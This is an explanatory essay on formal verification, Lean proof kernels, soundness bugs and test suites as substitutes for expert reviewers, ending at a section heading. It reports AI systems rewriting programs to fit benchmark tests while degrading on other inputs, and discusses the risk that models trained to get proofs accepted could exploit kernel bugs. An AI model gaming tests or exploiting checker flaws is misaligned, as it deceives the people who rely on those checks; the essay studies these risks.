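# Formal verification and automated checkers as substitutes for human experts

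## What an expert reviewer does, and which part a checker can take over

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program, machine or argument has the required properties, and having software check the proof. It is one form of automated checking, in which a program accepts or rejects finished work by fixed rules, regardless of who or what produced it. Checkers range from a few lines of code that confirm a sum to programs that go through proofs thousands of pages long.

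Checkers do some of the work that institutions otherwise give to experts. Journals have mathematicians referee papers, and software companies have engineers review their colleagues' changes before they go live. People have argued about how far software can replace these reviewers since at least 1979, when the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis objected that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by reading, criticising and reusing it, and that nobody would do this with a long mechanical proof.

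### Finding and checking

Around 1960, contestants in a school mathematics competition had five minutes to factor 8051, which means writing it as a product of smaller whole numbers. Pomerance, who later invented a leading method for factoring large numbers, missed the problem. He recalls in *A Tale of Two Sieves* (1996) that he spent a couple of minutes looking for a trick, which left him too little time to try divisors one by one. The trick was to write 8051 as 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7². Since a² − b² equals (a − b)(a + b), the factors are 83 and 97.

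A person who could never have found the factors of 8051 can still confirm that they are 83 and 97. 83 × 100 is 8300, and subtracting 83 × 3, which is 249, leaves 8051. This check works the same way whether the factors came from algebra, luck or someone else's work.

Even here, finding the factors takes more work than checking them. Someone trying the prime numbers in order would do 23 divisions before reaching 83, but could confirm the answer with one multiplication. The gap becomes enormous with larger numbers. A 1970s *Scientific American* column reported an estimate that factoring one 129-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years. According to Pomerance, it was factored in 1994, and a patient person could confirm the result with pencil and paper. The difficulty of finding factors depends on the knowledge available to people and machines at the time. Anthropic (2026) announced jointly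 with OpenAI in early December that tests of unreleased AI models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The two companies did not name the systems affected, so it would be rash to assume that factoring large numbers will remain infeasible, though multiplying the factors to check them is easy either way.

Checking that 83 × 97 = 8051 is useful only if someone has specified the problem correctly. A contestant who copied the number down wrongly would have the wrong answer even though the multiplication was right. And if the task asks only for two whole numbers whose product is 8051, then 1 × 8051 is a valid but useless answer.

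### Four jobs in one review

Expert reviewers do four jobs at once, and it helps to pull them apart.

Part of an expert reviewer's job is deciding what has to be shown. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of whole numbers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one programmer would return 1, 2, 3, 4, keeping a single copy of the 2. Another would return 1, 3, 4, removing every number that appears more than once. Both readings are sensible, and only the person who made the request can choose between them. In mathematics, this part of the job includes deciding whether a result is worth anyone's time. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University and a former journal editor, points out in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* that the software Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, which is correct but uninteresting.

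Someone then has to check that the work shows what it claims to show, for example that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones, or that a program returns the right list for every input and not only the ones its author tried. This line-by-line checking is slow, and it is the part of reviewing most like routine arithmetic, such as multiplying 83 by 97.

A reviewer also judges whether a proof's assumptions hold in practice. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, led work on a tool that proves graphics processor programs free of one common kind of bug. Audiences kept asking whether anyone could trust the compiler, the software that translates such a program into machine instructions. The proofs covered only the program as written, so a faulty compiler could still add errors. When Donaldson's group later tested compilers of this sort, they found more than 50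 bugs.

The remaining part of the reviewer's work is understanding why the result holds. Multiplying 83 by 97 confirms that the product is 8051. Someone who has seen that 8051 is 90² − 7² can also quickly factor 8091, which is 90² − 3², or 87 × 93, and can tell that the method will be slow on numbers whose factors are far apart. Mathematicians read proofs largely for this understanding, hoping to use the idea elsewhere.

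In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026), who write from consulting and management rather than mathematics, observe that a referee who goes through a proof line by line also notices in passing whether the theorem makes sense, because nobody can follow the argument without understanding the objects in it. If a machine does the line-by-line reading, someone has to check deliberately whether the theorem makes sense.

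### What each tool takes on

The pair 83 and 97 is a certificate, an object that lets a checker confirm a claim with little effort. *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) describes the general pattern. A user enters x and receives an answer y and a certificate w, then confirms, by hand or with a program, that w proves y is the correct answer for x. Here x is 8051, y is the claim that it has smaller factors, and w is the pair. The checker is a program that multiplies the pair, compares the product with 8051, and rejects any pair containing a 1.

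This approach is attractive in practice because only the checker has to be right. In *How to Trust the Output of Your Program*, Neumann, Rizkallah and Schmidt describe an error in LEDA, a widely used software library. The error was in a routine that decides whether a network can be drawn on paper without crossing lines, and it surfaced only after years of heavy use. If such a routine also produces a drawing when it answers "yes", a much simpler program can confirm that answer by checking the drawing for crossings. Kurt Mehlhorn, who helped develop these methods, notes in lecture slides that users need not understand the main program, and that its owner could even keep it secret and publish only the checker.

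A specification is a precise statement of what a program must do, like the formal statement of a theorem in mathematics. Someone still has to decide what must be shown, and the specification records that decision. For the stricter reading of "remove duplicates", Lahiri offers two conditions: every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input is in the result. But for the input 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the result 4, 3, 3, 1 meets both conditions, so a program could satisfy this specification and still return a list with a duplicate in it.

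A test suite is a set of chosen inputs with the results or properties expected of each. One test might pair the input 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 with the result 1, 3, 4, and another might pair 5, 5 with the empty list. Running the suite takes over the checking only for those inputs. The first test would catch the program that returns 4, 3, 3, 1, even though that program meets the more general specification. Tests also need someone who already has the right answers. Neumann and colleagues remark that these are often hard to get, since people would hardly need the program if the answers were easy to find.

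A program verifier is a tool that tries to prove automatically that a program meets its specification. In Dafny, a programmer writes the code, the specification and some hints, such as a fact that stays true each time a loop repeats. The tool turns these into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver. If the solver succeeds on the program for removing duplicates, the two conditions hold for every possible input list, which no number of tests could establish. But the verifier checks the program against whatever specification it receives, including one that permits 4, 3, 3, 1.

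In proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, people write statements and proofs in a formal language, and a small core program called the kernel checks every step. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, give the simple example of proving that 3 is odd. A number n is odd if some whole number k makes n equal to 2k + 1, so the proof supplies k = 1 and the kernel confirms that 2 × 1 + 1 is 3. The proof is a certificate in the same sense as the pair 83 and 97, and Freer and Subramanian describe the design as a small trusted checker paired with a search that nobody has to trust. Their larger example is a rule for access to a computer system, under which a single "deny" anywhere in a list of decisions means refusal, and a short proof covers lists of every length.

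These tools all do the second job, the checking. Proof assistants also help somewhat with the assumptions, because they accept a proof only once its author has written down every condition it needs, including those a mathematician would normally leave unstated. This gives the reviewer a complete list, but a person still has to judge whether it fits the world or what somebody wanted. A proof that the kernel accepts also may not help readers understand why the theorem is true.

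### Why the question has become pressing

AI now produces proofs and code faster than experts can read them. *Where will all the papers go?* (Craven, 2026) reports that the number of mathematics papers posted each month to the arXiv, the field's main public repository, rose from 4,040 in January 2026 to 6,307 in August. Craven, a mathematician at the University of Birmingham, expects to be able to produce two papers a day on minor but useful problems, and to read them closely enough that any remaining errors would be subtle. The supply of qualified referees has not kept up. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, called this industrial pollution and repeated their 1979 objection that human attention is finite and that a result nobody has digested is not yet part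 of mathematics. Their objection is about understanding, so it would hold even if every proof were correct.

Human papers contain errors too. A chart in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) summarises a search for counterexamples to the claims in mathematics papers. About 6 percent of 656 papers from before August 2026 had a central claim that needed reworking, compared with 1.5 percent of 137 papers from August and September. Part of the drop may be because many mathematicians have started running drafts through an AI model before posting them, though the later figure represents only two papers.

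Software companies report the same squeeze. Output of code per engineer at Anthropic grew by 200 percent in a year, and Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) concedes that many changes get a skim where they need a close reading. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, relays figures from Meta: over a year the typical change grew by 106 percent in lines of code, and each developer submitted 51 percent more changes, which multiplies out to roughly three times as much code per developer to review. One engineer told the researchers behind *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) that reading a piece of AI-generated work takes three to four times as long as generating it. In a survey of 377 engineers and managers that Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports, 45 percent called review capacity their biggest bottleneck and only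 26 percent felt very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as well as human ones. (A company that sells review tools paid for the survey.)

One remedy is to have AI do the reviewing, and 47 percent of the people in that survey say their organisations already let AI agents review the code those agents wrote. But unlike a checker, an AI model follows no fixed rules when it judges a program, and it can go wrong in the same way as the model that wrote the code. AI review also doesn't seem to relieve the pressure by itself. Murphy-Hill (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 people at one large software company and found that those who used AI for review had no less difficulty keeping up.

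### Three possible answers

Suppose, then, that checkers take over as much of the checking as they can. What happens to the need for experts?

The need for expertise might disappear. Early in 2026, a 23-year-old used ChatGPT and Lean to solve a problem of the mathematician Paul Erdős that had been open for 60 years, in just over 80 minutes of computing time. The Simons Foundation, which has helped fund Lean's development, argues that mathematicians can build on a machine-checked result regardless of who published it or where. The Erdős example is weaker evidence that nobody needs expertise than it looks, because Erdős had already decided what was worth proving.

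The need for expertise might instead shrink. Donaldson had no experience with Lean before using it for a sizeable proof with AI's help, and believes such help lowers the expertise a person needs to use these tools productively. Donaldson suspects the world will end up with fewer deep experts and many more people who know enough to be effective. People who expect the need to shrink often argue that a specification is easier to judge than the work that must satisfy it.

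Expertise might instead move from reading the work to writing and judging specifications. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that in software, once AI writes the code, good specifications become the scarce resource, and the knowledge of what a system is for stays with people. Murphy-Hill found that reviewers were already turning towards questions of design and intent. In mathematics, Kallel and El Louadi measured the files behind ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026. The machine-checked proofs were 379 times the size of the statements that a human would have to read. But the statements relied on 218 definitions written for these results, and a reader would have to compare each one with the standard meaning of the term.

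Those who expect the need for experts to shrink and those who expect it to shift agree that someone must read the statement, but they disagree about how much that person has to know. Anyone who can follow a worked example can read the statement for "remove duplicates". One of the ten results concerns a conjecture about von Neumann algebras (a topic in advanced analysis), and Kallel and El Louadi think its reader has to be a specialist in that field who is also fluent in Lean and willing to spend days on it.

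## How a proof assistant checks a proof that nobody has read

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean code. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that there was no readable paper because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof as correct. Lean checks a proof of a few lines in the same way, and the process is easier to follow in a proof that short.

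### A small proof, step by step

To check a proof that two odd numbers always add up to an even number, Lean first needs a formal statement of the claim. A number is odd if it equals 2k + 1 for some whole number k, and even if it equals 2k for some k. The formal statement is that for all whole numbers m and n, if m and n are odd, then m + n is even. Lean will accept any grammatical statement at this stage, even a false one, because stating something is separate from proving it.

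Since m and n are odd, m equals 2a + 1 and n equals 2b + 1 for some a and b. To prove that m + n is even, the author has to name a number whose double is m + n, in this case a + b + 1. That leaves the equation (2a + 1) + (2b + 1) = 2(a + b + 1), which follows from laws of arithmetic already proved in Lean.

Lean stores the proof as one expression built from smaller pieces, each of which proves its own statement. The main rule for joining pieces is that if one proves "if A, then B" and another proves A, together they prove B. The kernel works out what each piece proves. At every join, it checks that the second piece proves the A that the first requires, and at the end it checks that the whole expression proves the theorem. Suppose the author had named a + b instead of a + b + 1 as half of (2a + 1) + (2b + 1). The proof would need a piece showing that (2a + 1) + (2b + 1) equals 2(a + b). That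 equation is false, so whatever the author put there would prove something else, and the kernel would reject it.

Real kernels are more complicated than this because they also have to calculate, so that "2 + 2" and "4" match when the kernel compares statements. They also have to handle definitions of new kinds of object. For example, a natural number is either 0 or the number after another natural number, and Lean's kernel derives the rule of proof by induction from that definition. Definitions like this, which list the ways of building an object, are called inductive, and some are far more complicated than that of the natural numbers.

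People rarely write proof expressions by hand. They use tactics, which are small programs that search for a proof of the current goal, or they ask an AI model. Nobody has to trust either, because the kernel checks only the expression they produce.

A proof assistant meets the de Bruijn criterion if it produces proofs simple enough for a small independent program to check. The criterion is named after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, who followed it in Automath, an early proof assistant of the late 1960s. A small checking program, or kernel, is easier to get right, and a sceptic who distrusts it can write another one and run it on the same proof.

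Some other proof assistants, such as Isabelle and its relatives, don't have to keep the proof. Instead, the rest of the program can obtain a theorem only by calling a few trusted functions, each of which applies a rule of logic. A teaching text, *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, compares the two designs and warns that neither is automatically sound, since both depend on the basic rules being correct.

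### Axioms, gaps and second opinions

When the kernel accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from whatever the proof assumes, and Lean lets authors add their own assumptions. An author who is stuck can write "sorry" in place of an argument and carry on. An author can also declare any statement an axiom, including the theorem that needed proving. Both are useful while work is in progress. Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems, and a leftover "sorry" appears in that list.

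For most modern mathematics, the list contains only three standard axioms. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second allows a proof to pick an element from any collection that isn't empty. The third makes objects equal once they have been grouped as equivalent, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become the same number. Mathematicians use all three without comment, so a fourth axiom on the list would be a reason to look more closely.

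Lean files also contain programs that run while Lean builds the proof, and badly behaved code could interfere with what Lean displays. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore separates honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead. It considers the tick marks in the editor enough for honest work, but puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the malicious category, whatever the intentions behind them.

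For proofs from untrusted sources, The Lean Language Reference recommends a tool called comparator. The user writes a short file containing only the statement to be proved. Comparator builds the untrusted code in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, and exports the finished proof as plain data, which can't run and so can't interfere with anything. Outside the sandbox, comparator has a proof-checking kernel replay every step, then confirms that the proof establishes the statement in the user's file. Kernels written by other people can also read the exported proof. According to the reference, the check is meaningful only if the user's statement is correct and the sandbox is safe.

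### Four questions about "checked in Lean"

A claim that a proof "is checked in Lean" could refer to any of these stages. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, tried to pin it down in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog. The occasion was OpenAI's October release of manuscripts, about 45 percent of which came with Lean code. Buzzard asks four questions:

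1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors?
3. Does the code prove that statement, and not some other?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it depend on a bug in Lean's kernel?

Only the first question needs someone who understands the mathematics, and it can be hard even for them. Computers can answer the other three, but someone still has to run the checks. When Buzzard wrote, nobody had run them for many of the OpenAI papers, although he saw no reason to expect failures.

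The first question is much easier when the statement uses only definitions from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that more than 700 people have contributed to Mathlib since Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl started it in 2017, and that it now holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in 2.5 million lines. Experts review what goes into Mathlib, and thousands of later proofs build on its definitions, so a wrong definition has a good chance of causing a problem that somebody notices. A new definition written for one AI-generated proof has not had that review or use.

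### Certifying the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number (one with a real and an imaginary part) and returns another. The points where it returns zero determine how evenly the primes are spread. Some of these points are easy to find, such as −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all the others have real part 1/2. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that claimed proofs turn up every year and almost all are wrong. Mathematicians have learned to be wary of them.

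Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public log of the checks on the day of the release. Lean compiled all 175,187 files without an error, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). The axiom reports for the main theorem and four related theorems that Alpöge had also proved listed only the three standard axioms. Sutherland then compared the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies, byte for byte, to check that the proof did not rely on an altered copy of Mathlib in which "zeta function" meant something easier.

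To answer Buzzard's third question, members of the Lean community wrote a file that states the hypothesis and imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools compared this statement with the theorem that Alpöge's code proves and found them identical.

To answer the fourth question, Sutherland exported the whole proof, about 62 gigabytes of data, and gave it to other kernels. The results by 22:05 UTC that evening were as follows.

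| Checker | Written in | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel, file by file | C++ | Accepted all 175,187 files | Finished about 18:17 UTC |
| nanoda, on the export | Rust | Accepted | 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche, on the export | Lean | Accepted | 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| lean4lean, file by file | Lean | Accepted all 175,187 files, five of them only after a rerun with a higher step limit | Finished about 21:55 UTC |
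| Official kernel, on the export | C++ | Still running | Uses one thread only |

By the following afternoon, when the Lean and Mathlib communities published their certificate, the official kernel and several checkers written by outside programmers had also accepted the export. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export file.

Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, an AI tool from Anthropic. Anthropic also employs Alpöge, and its model Claude helped find the proof. This would be a conflict of interest for a human referee, but it matters little here because Sutherland published the files, their digital fingerprints and the commands. Anyone with a computer that has about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the checks without AI, or with their own kernels.

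Machines couldn't answer the first question, so the certificate relies on experts in Lean and number theory who had vetted Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis. In words, the one-line definition is that if the zeta function is zero at s, then s has real part 1/2, unless s is −2, −4, −6 and so on, or s is 1. The last exception may puzzle a number theorist, since the zeta function has no value at 1. But Lean requires a function to have a value at every input, so Mathlib had to assign one, and the exception keeps that made-up value from affecting the hypothesis. Noticing and judging such a detail takes someone who knows both Lean and the zeta function.

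The line is short because it relies on existing definitions of complex numbers, the zeta function and much else. Sutherland's export of the five theorem statements, without their proofs, contains 51,692 definitions and supporting results, compared with 1,468,418 in the full export. The statements therefore account for a small but not trivial part of the whole, and they were manageable in a day only because Mathlib's contributors had spent years on this material. If Alpöge's theorem had needed new definitions, the kernels would have finished just as quickly, but the certificate would have had to wait for people to read them. The certificate covers only the Riemann hypothesis, not Alpöge's more general result about related functions.

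Torres reports that on the same day the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft of a paper proof of the same hypothesis, by Alessandro Masullo, and that within hours readers using AI models had reported problems in it. Readers can find errors in such a draft very quickly, but if they find none, they still have to decide how many careful readings are enough. The proof assistant gave a definite answer on Alpöge's proof, even though nobody could yet explain why the proof works.

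### Who can run the check

Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, so formalizing it meant translating known mathematics into Lean and filling in every gap. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude did this in 11 days, working largely on its own, and produced 13 million lines of Lean with 29,500 intermediate theorems. For comparison, Hales puts the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, at 500,000 lines and 20 years of human work.

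The statement of Fermat's theorem was easy to handle because it uses only whole numbers, powers and addition. Compiling the proof was harder. Anthropic had asked Buzzard to look at the code before the announcement, and he writes on Xena that his own machine quickly ran out of memory. He told the company he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled.

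One of the world's leading experts on formalizing this theorem therefore had to borrow equipment from the company whose work he was checking to carry out the most mechanical of the four steps, and his mathematical knowledge did not help with that. The Riemann proof was even larger, but many people with large machines joined in, and nobody had to take one party's word for the result.

Size could become a more serious limit. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, De Moura (2026), who created Lean, mentions one Lean project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion. De Moura says the current way of using outside kernels will not work for developments that large, which would need a more compact export format and a way to recheck only the parts that have changed. If only a few companies can run the checks, everyone else will have to trust those companies'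 results instead of verifying the proofs themselves.

### When the kernel is wrong

All of this assumes that kernels reject invalid proofs. A soundness bug is a mistake that lets a kernel accept one, and a single bug can make any statement provable, because in ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction.

Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean at the non-profit that develops it, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that Lean's kernel had very few such bugs for years. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs, and discoveries briefly spiked in Lean's kernel, the outside checkers and other proof assistants. On 22 July the Lean developers fixed a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of an OpenAI model. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), the bug did not affect anyone who used comparator.

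A more worrying case came three days later, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds 1. Starting from 3, this gives 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1. Lean's official kernel and nanoda, the main independent kernel, both accepted Kumar's proof.

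De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the false proof got past both kernels because they had unrelated bugs. The official kernel left out a check on certain complicated inductive definitions. Nanoda made that check but left out a different one. Kiran Gopinathan simplified the problem and reported it on 28 July, and the Lean developers had a fix ready within an hour. The nanoda bug was already fixed by then, but Kumar's copy was a week old. An up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

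How much a second kernel helps depends on where errors come from. It helps a great deal against honest mistakes, because a mathematician who slips has no reason to hit a bug in one kernel, let alone bugs in two kernels with the same expression. Whether someone can find a flawed proof that passes by deliberately searching for one depends on effort, and AI has made that search easier. Each additional kernel still makes it harder, but nobody can simply multiply the failure rates together as if the bugs were random.

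AI systems have so far shown little sign of exploiting bugs in proof checkers unprompted. Breitner has not seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody explicitly asked it to, and regards apparent counterexamples as publicity stunts. Relying too heavily on this would be unwise, since developers train models to get proofs accepted, and exploiting a kernel bug is one way to do that.

The Collatz episode also showed that two kernels can be less independent than they look. Lean4lean, a separate checker by Carneiro, had the same bug as the official kernel because Carneiro had modelled the faulty part on the official code.

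After the episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialised in security to look for more mistakes in the official kernel and found several. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) describes five changes that month as fixing soundness problems. Two of these problems, including the Collatz bug, could let a false proof through comparator if the user did not also run an outside kernel.

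### A dispute about kernel design

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that the problem is deeper than a missing check because Lean and Rocq put far too much into their kernels. The Collatz bug was in the Lean kernel's built-in rules for inductive definitions. Paulson traces a number of soundness bugs in Rocq to similar built-in machinery for recursive functions, which are defined in terms of themselves.

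Isabelle and a simpler system, HOL Light, construct such definitions from a few basic principles, using ordinary proofs. A mistake in the construction therefore causes a proof to fail instead of producing a false theorem. Paulson admits that the work is like "breaking rocks", and that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, though fewer. For people who care most about soundness, he recommends HOL Light or its relative HOL4, or best of all Candle, a version of HOL Light with a proof of its own correctness.

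Paulson also doubts that independent checkers are worth the trouble. He knew of no case of one catching an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, and in the Collatz case nanoda, one such checker, failed as well.

Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda caught all the additional bugs Selsam had found. That is a partial answer, since those bugs were all in the official kernel and not in the second one. But people found them by looking for bugs, so Paulson could still say that no outside checker has stopped a false theorem that somebody put forward in earnest, and de Moura could reply that hardly any such theorems have come up. The argument for a smaller kernel seems stronger, and Lean's developers have partly accepted it. They are simplifying the kernel's logic, and Breitner has written a tool that constructs any inductive definition in Lean from five basic ones, which is quite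 close to what Paulson recommends.

### Kernels with proofs of their own

The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that compares checkers for Lean, listed 36 of them in late November 2026, including some written in COBOL and TeX. It tests them on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. The official kernel judges every proof correctly, though testing can't show that a checker has no bugs. Nine of the 36 checkers accept at least one invalid proof, and the worst accepts six, so approval from a few good checkers is better evidence than approval from many checkers of mixed quality.

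Breitner wanted a checker mathematically proven never to accept a false theorem. His first attempt, which began on 30 July, justified each of its steps in set theory as it went along. After a few weeks it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow, and he gave it up.

The result was con-leche, which De Moura calls the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proven consistent. Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. Each Lean object can be read as a set and each Lean statement as a claim about sets, and whatever con-leche accepts is true under that reading. A contradiction can't be true, so con-leche can never accept a proof of one. This rules out programming mistakes like those of July and addresses the worry that Lean's logic might itself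 be flawed. Con-leche is also fast, checking all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

As with Donaldson's tool, the proof covers only the source code. Con-leche's trusted base, everything that must be correct for its verdict to count, therefore still includes the compiler and the other software beneath it. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a bug in Lean's runtime, the software that Lean programs need to run. The bug, which was found with AI assistance, led Lean to mark a nonsensical proof as correct even though the kernel's logic was sound.

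Con-ron is Breitner's safeguard against faults of that kind. It is an AI translation of con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and a further machine-checked proof shows that it follows the same checking procedure. The two programs depend on different compilers and runtimes, which are unlikely to contain the same bug. Both were ready only just in time for the Riemann hypothesis. Sutherland found that the copies included with the latest version of Lean neither accepted nor rejected Alpöge's proof, because they did not yet support one type of definition it uses, but a newer build of con-leche did support it.

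### Who checks the checker?

An old objection to checking proofs with a program is that the program seems to need a second program to check it, then a third to check the second, and so on without end. Con-leche makes the problem look worse, because the official Lean kernel, whose bugs were the reason for writing con-leche, checked the proof that con-leche is consistent.

The objection is not decisive, because the layers become less doubtful as they get smaller and serve more proofs. Alpöge's 17 million lines concern one group of theorems, while a kernel is a far shorter program that checks every theorem proved in Lean. Improving the kernel therefore benefits all of those theorems, whereas refereeing one paper does nothing for the next. Con-leche's consistency proof is also less circular than it seems, because anyone can check it with other kernels. The Lean Kernel Arena uses con-leche's own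 code as a test case, and most of the other checkers accept it. A bug in the official kernel could have spoiled the consistency proof only if the proof depended on that bug and the other kernels failed to detect it.

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent system of logic strong enough for arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so any argument that Lean is consistent has to assume something that Lean cannot prove. Con-leche's proof assumes that a form of set theory is consistent. Hales describes a result by Benjamin Werner that standard set theory translates into the type of logic Lean uses, and that this logic translates back into set theory with some additional axioms about very large infinite sets. Most mathematicians who referee papers already accept standard set theory, so this part of the trusted base adds little to what they believe.

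A machine-checked proof also relies on the compilers, the processors and the program that exports the statement, none of which a traditional referee has to trust. People can reduce the risk of an error in these by using different machines and different software, as they did in November. Finally, somebody has to read the theorem about con-leche and decide whether it states what a user of Lean needs. This is like checking whether Mathlib defines the Riemann hypothesis correctly, except that it requires a logician.

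So the regress ends at a fairly small set of assumptions, but keeping that set small takes continuous work by people with unusual skills. When Arthur Adjedj simplifies the official kernel, for instance, Breitner reviews the change, makes the same one in con-leche and repairs the consistency proof. Carneiro has spent years on a similar proof for lean4lean, following the official kernel more closely, and de Moura expected in October that it would be finished within months. This work requires a knowledge of type theory, set theory and compilers that few number theorists have, so number theorists who rely on Lean have to trust the small number of people who do it. Breitner began the work that led to con-leche while on leave, when he had no particular assignment.

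## What a passed test suite shows

Few programs come with a machine-checked proof, but most come with a test suite. If every test passes, the program behaved correctly on the tested inputs, in the judgement of whoever wrote the expected results. People routinely rely on programs for untested inputs too, and statistics can justify this under certain conditions.

### From passed tests to a failure rate

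Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of the inputs its users give it, and a tester picks n of those inputs at random. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a clean run would be a remarkable piece of luck. By convention statisticians often draw the line at 5 percent, so the tester looks for the p at which a clean run has exactly that chance:

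(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so np ≈ 3, or p ≈ 3/n.

When n is 3,000 tests without a failure, 3/n is one in 1,000. A program with a higher failure rate would pass all the tests less than 5 percent of the time, so the tester can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but these tests can't show it. A rate of one in 1,000 may not be good enough. A system that handles a million payments a day could get nearly 1,000 of them wrong every day without contradicting the test results. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million tests without a failure, which is one reason to want a proof that covers all inputs.

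The calculation makes three assumptions. First, the tester has to draw inputs as real use would produce them. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, gives the example of a medical device for patients, which trained nurses alone can't test adequately. Second, the trials have to be independent, so that passing one test doesn't make passing the next more likely. Third, the person or program that judges the output has to judge it correctly.

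Most test suites don't meet these conditions even when people write all the code. Programmers choose inputs by hand and often pick odd ones, such as an empty list, because they expect trouble there. This is a sensible way to find bugs and may find more than random inputs would, but nobody can use the formula to get a failure rate from 3,000 hand-picked tests.

### Knowing the right answer

Judging the output correctly is often the hardest condition to meet. Testers use the word "oracle" for whatever decides whether an output is right, and many programs lack a good one, which is called the oracle problem. For example, nobody knows in advance the shortest route between two given towns in a country with a million roads, so testers have no known answer to compare with a route planner's output.

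Property-based testing does not require the tester to know the exact answers. The tester writes down properties that every correct answer must have, and a tool generates thousands of random inputs and checks each output for those properties. A route between two towns, for example, must start at one and end at the other, use only roads that exist, and have the length that the planner reports. These checks would catch many bugs, but they would miss a planner that sends drivers on a pointless detour, because the detour can still have all of these properties.

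Metamorphic testing compares a program's answers to related questions. Suppose the planner finds a 40 km route between two towns. The tester deletes a road from the map and runs the planner again, and it finds a 38 km route. Deleting a road can't create a route, so the 38 km route already existed and the first answer was wrong. The tester has found a bug without knowing the shortest distance. But a planner that always ignores motorways would pass both this test and the property checks, since it makes the same mistake every time.

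Both methods need someone who knows which properties and relations hold. For example, one-way streets can make the route from A to B longer than the route from B to A, but a tester could easily require the two to be equal.

An older program can sometimes act as the oracle. In *AIChilles*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 30 programs that AI systems had repeatedly rewritten to score higher on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. They ran each new program and its human-written original on valid inputs outside the benchmark and found 49 distinct weaknesses where the new program did worse. In 25 cases it was much slower, in 11 it used much more memory, in 7 it crashed or gave an invalid result where the original worked, and in 6 its solution was poorer. One AI system had turned a 45-line program for assigning AI models to processors into 456 lines that scored better on the benchmark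 but slowed down badly as the number of processors grew.

When Zhou and colleagues penalised such weaknesses during the rewriting, the final programs avoided them, but the benchmark gains shrank and some programs ended up close to the human original. At least part of the improvement had therefore come from fitting the tests.

### The database that didn't store its data

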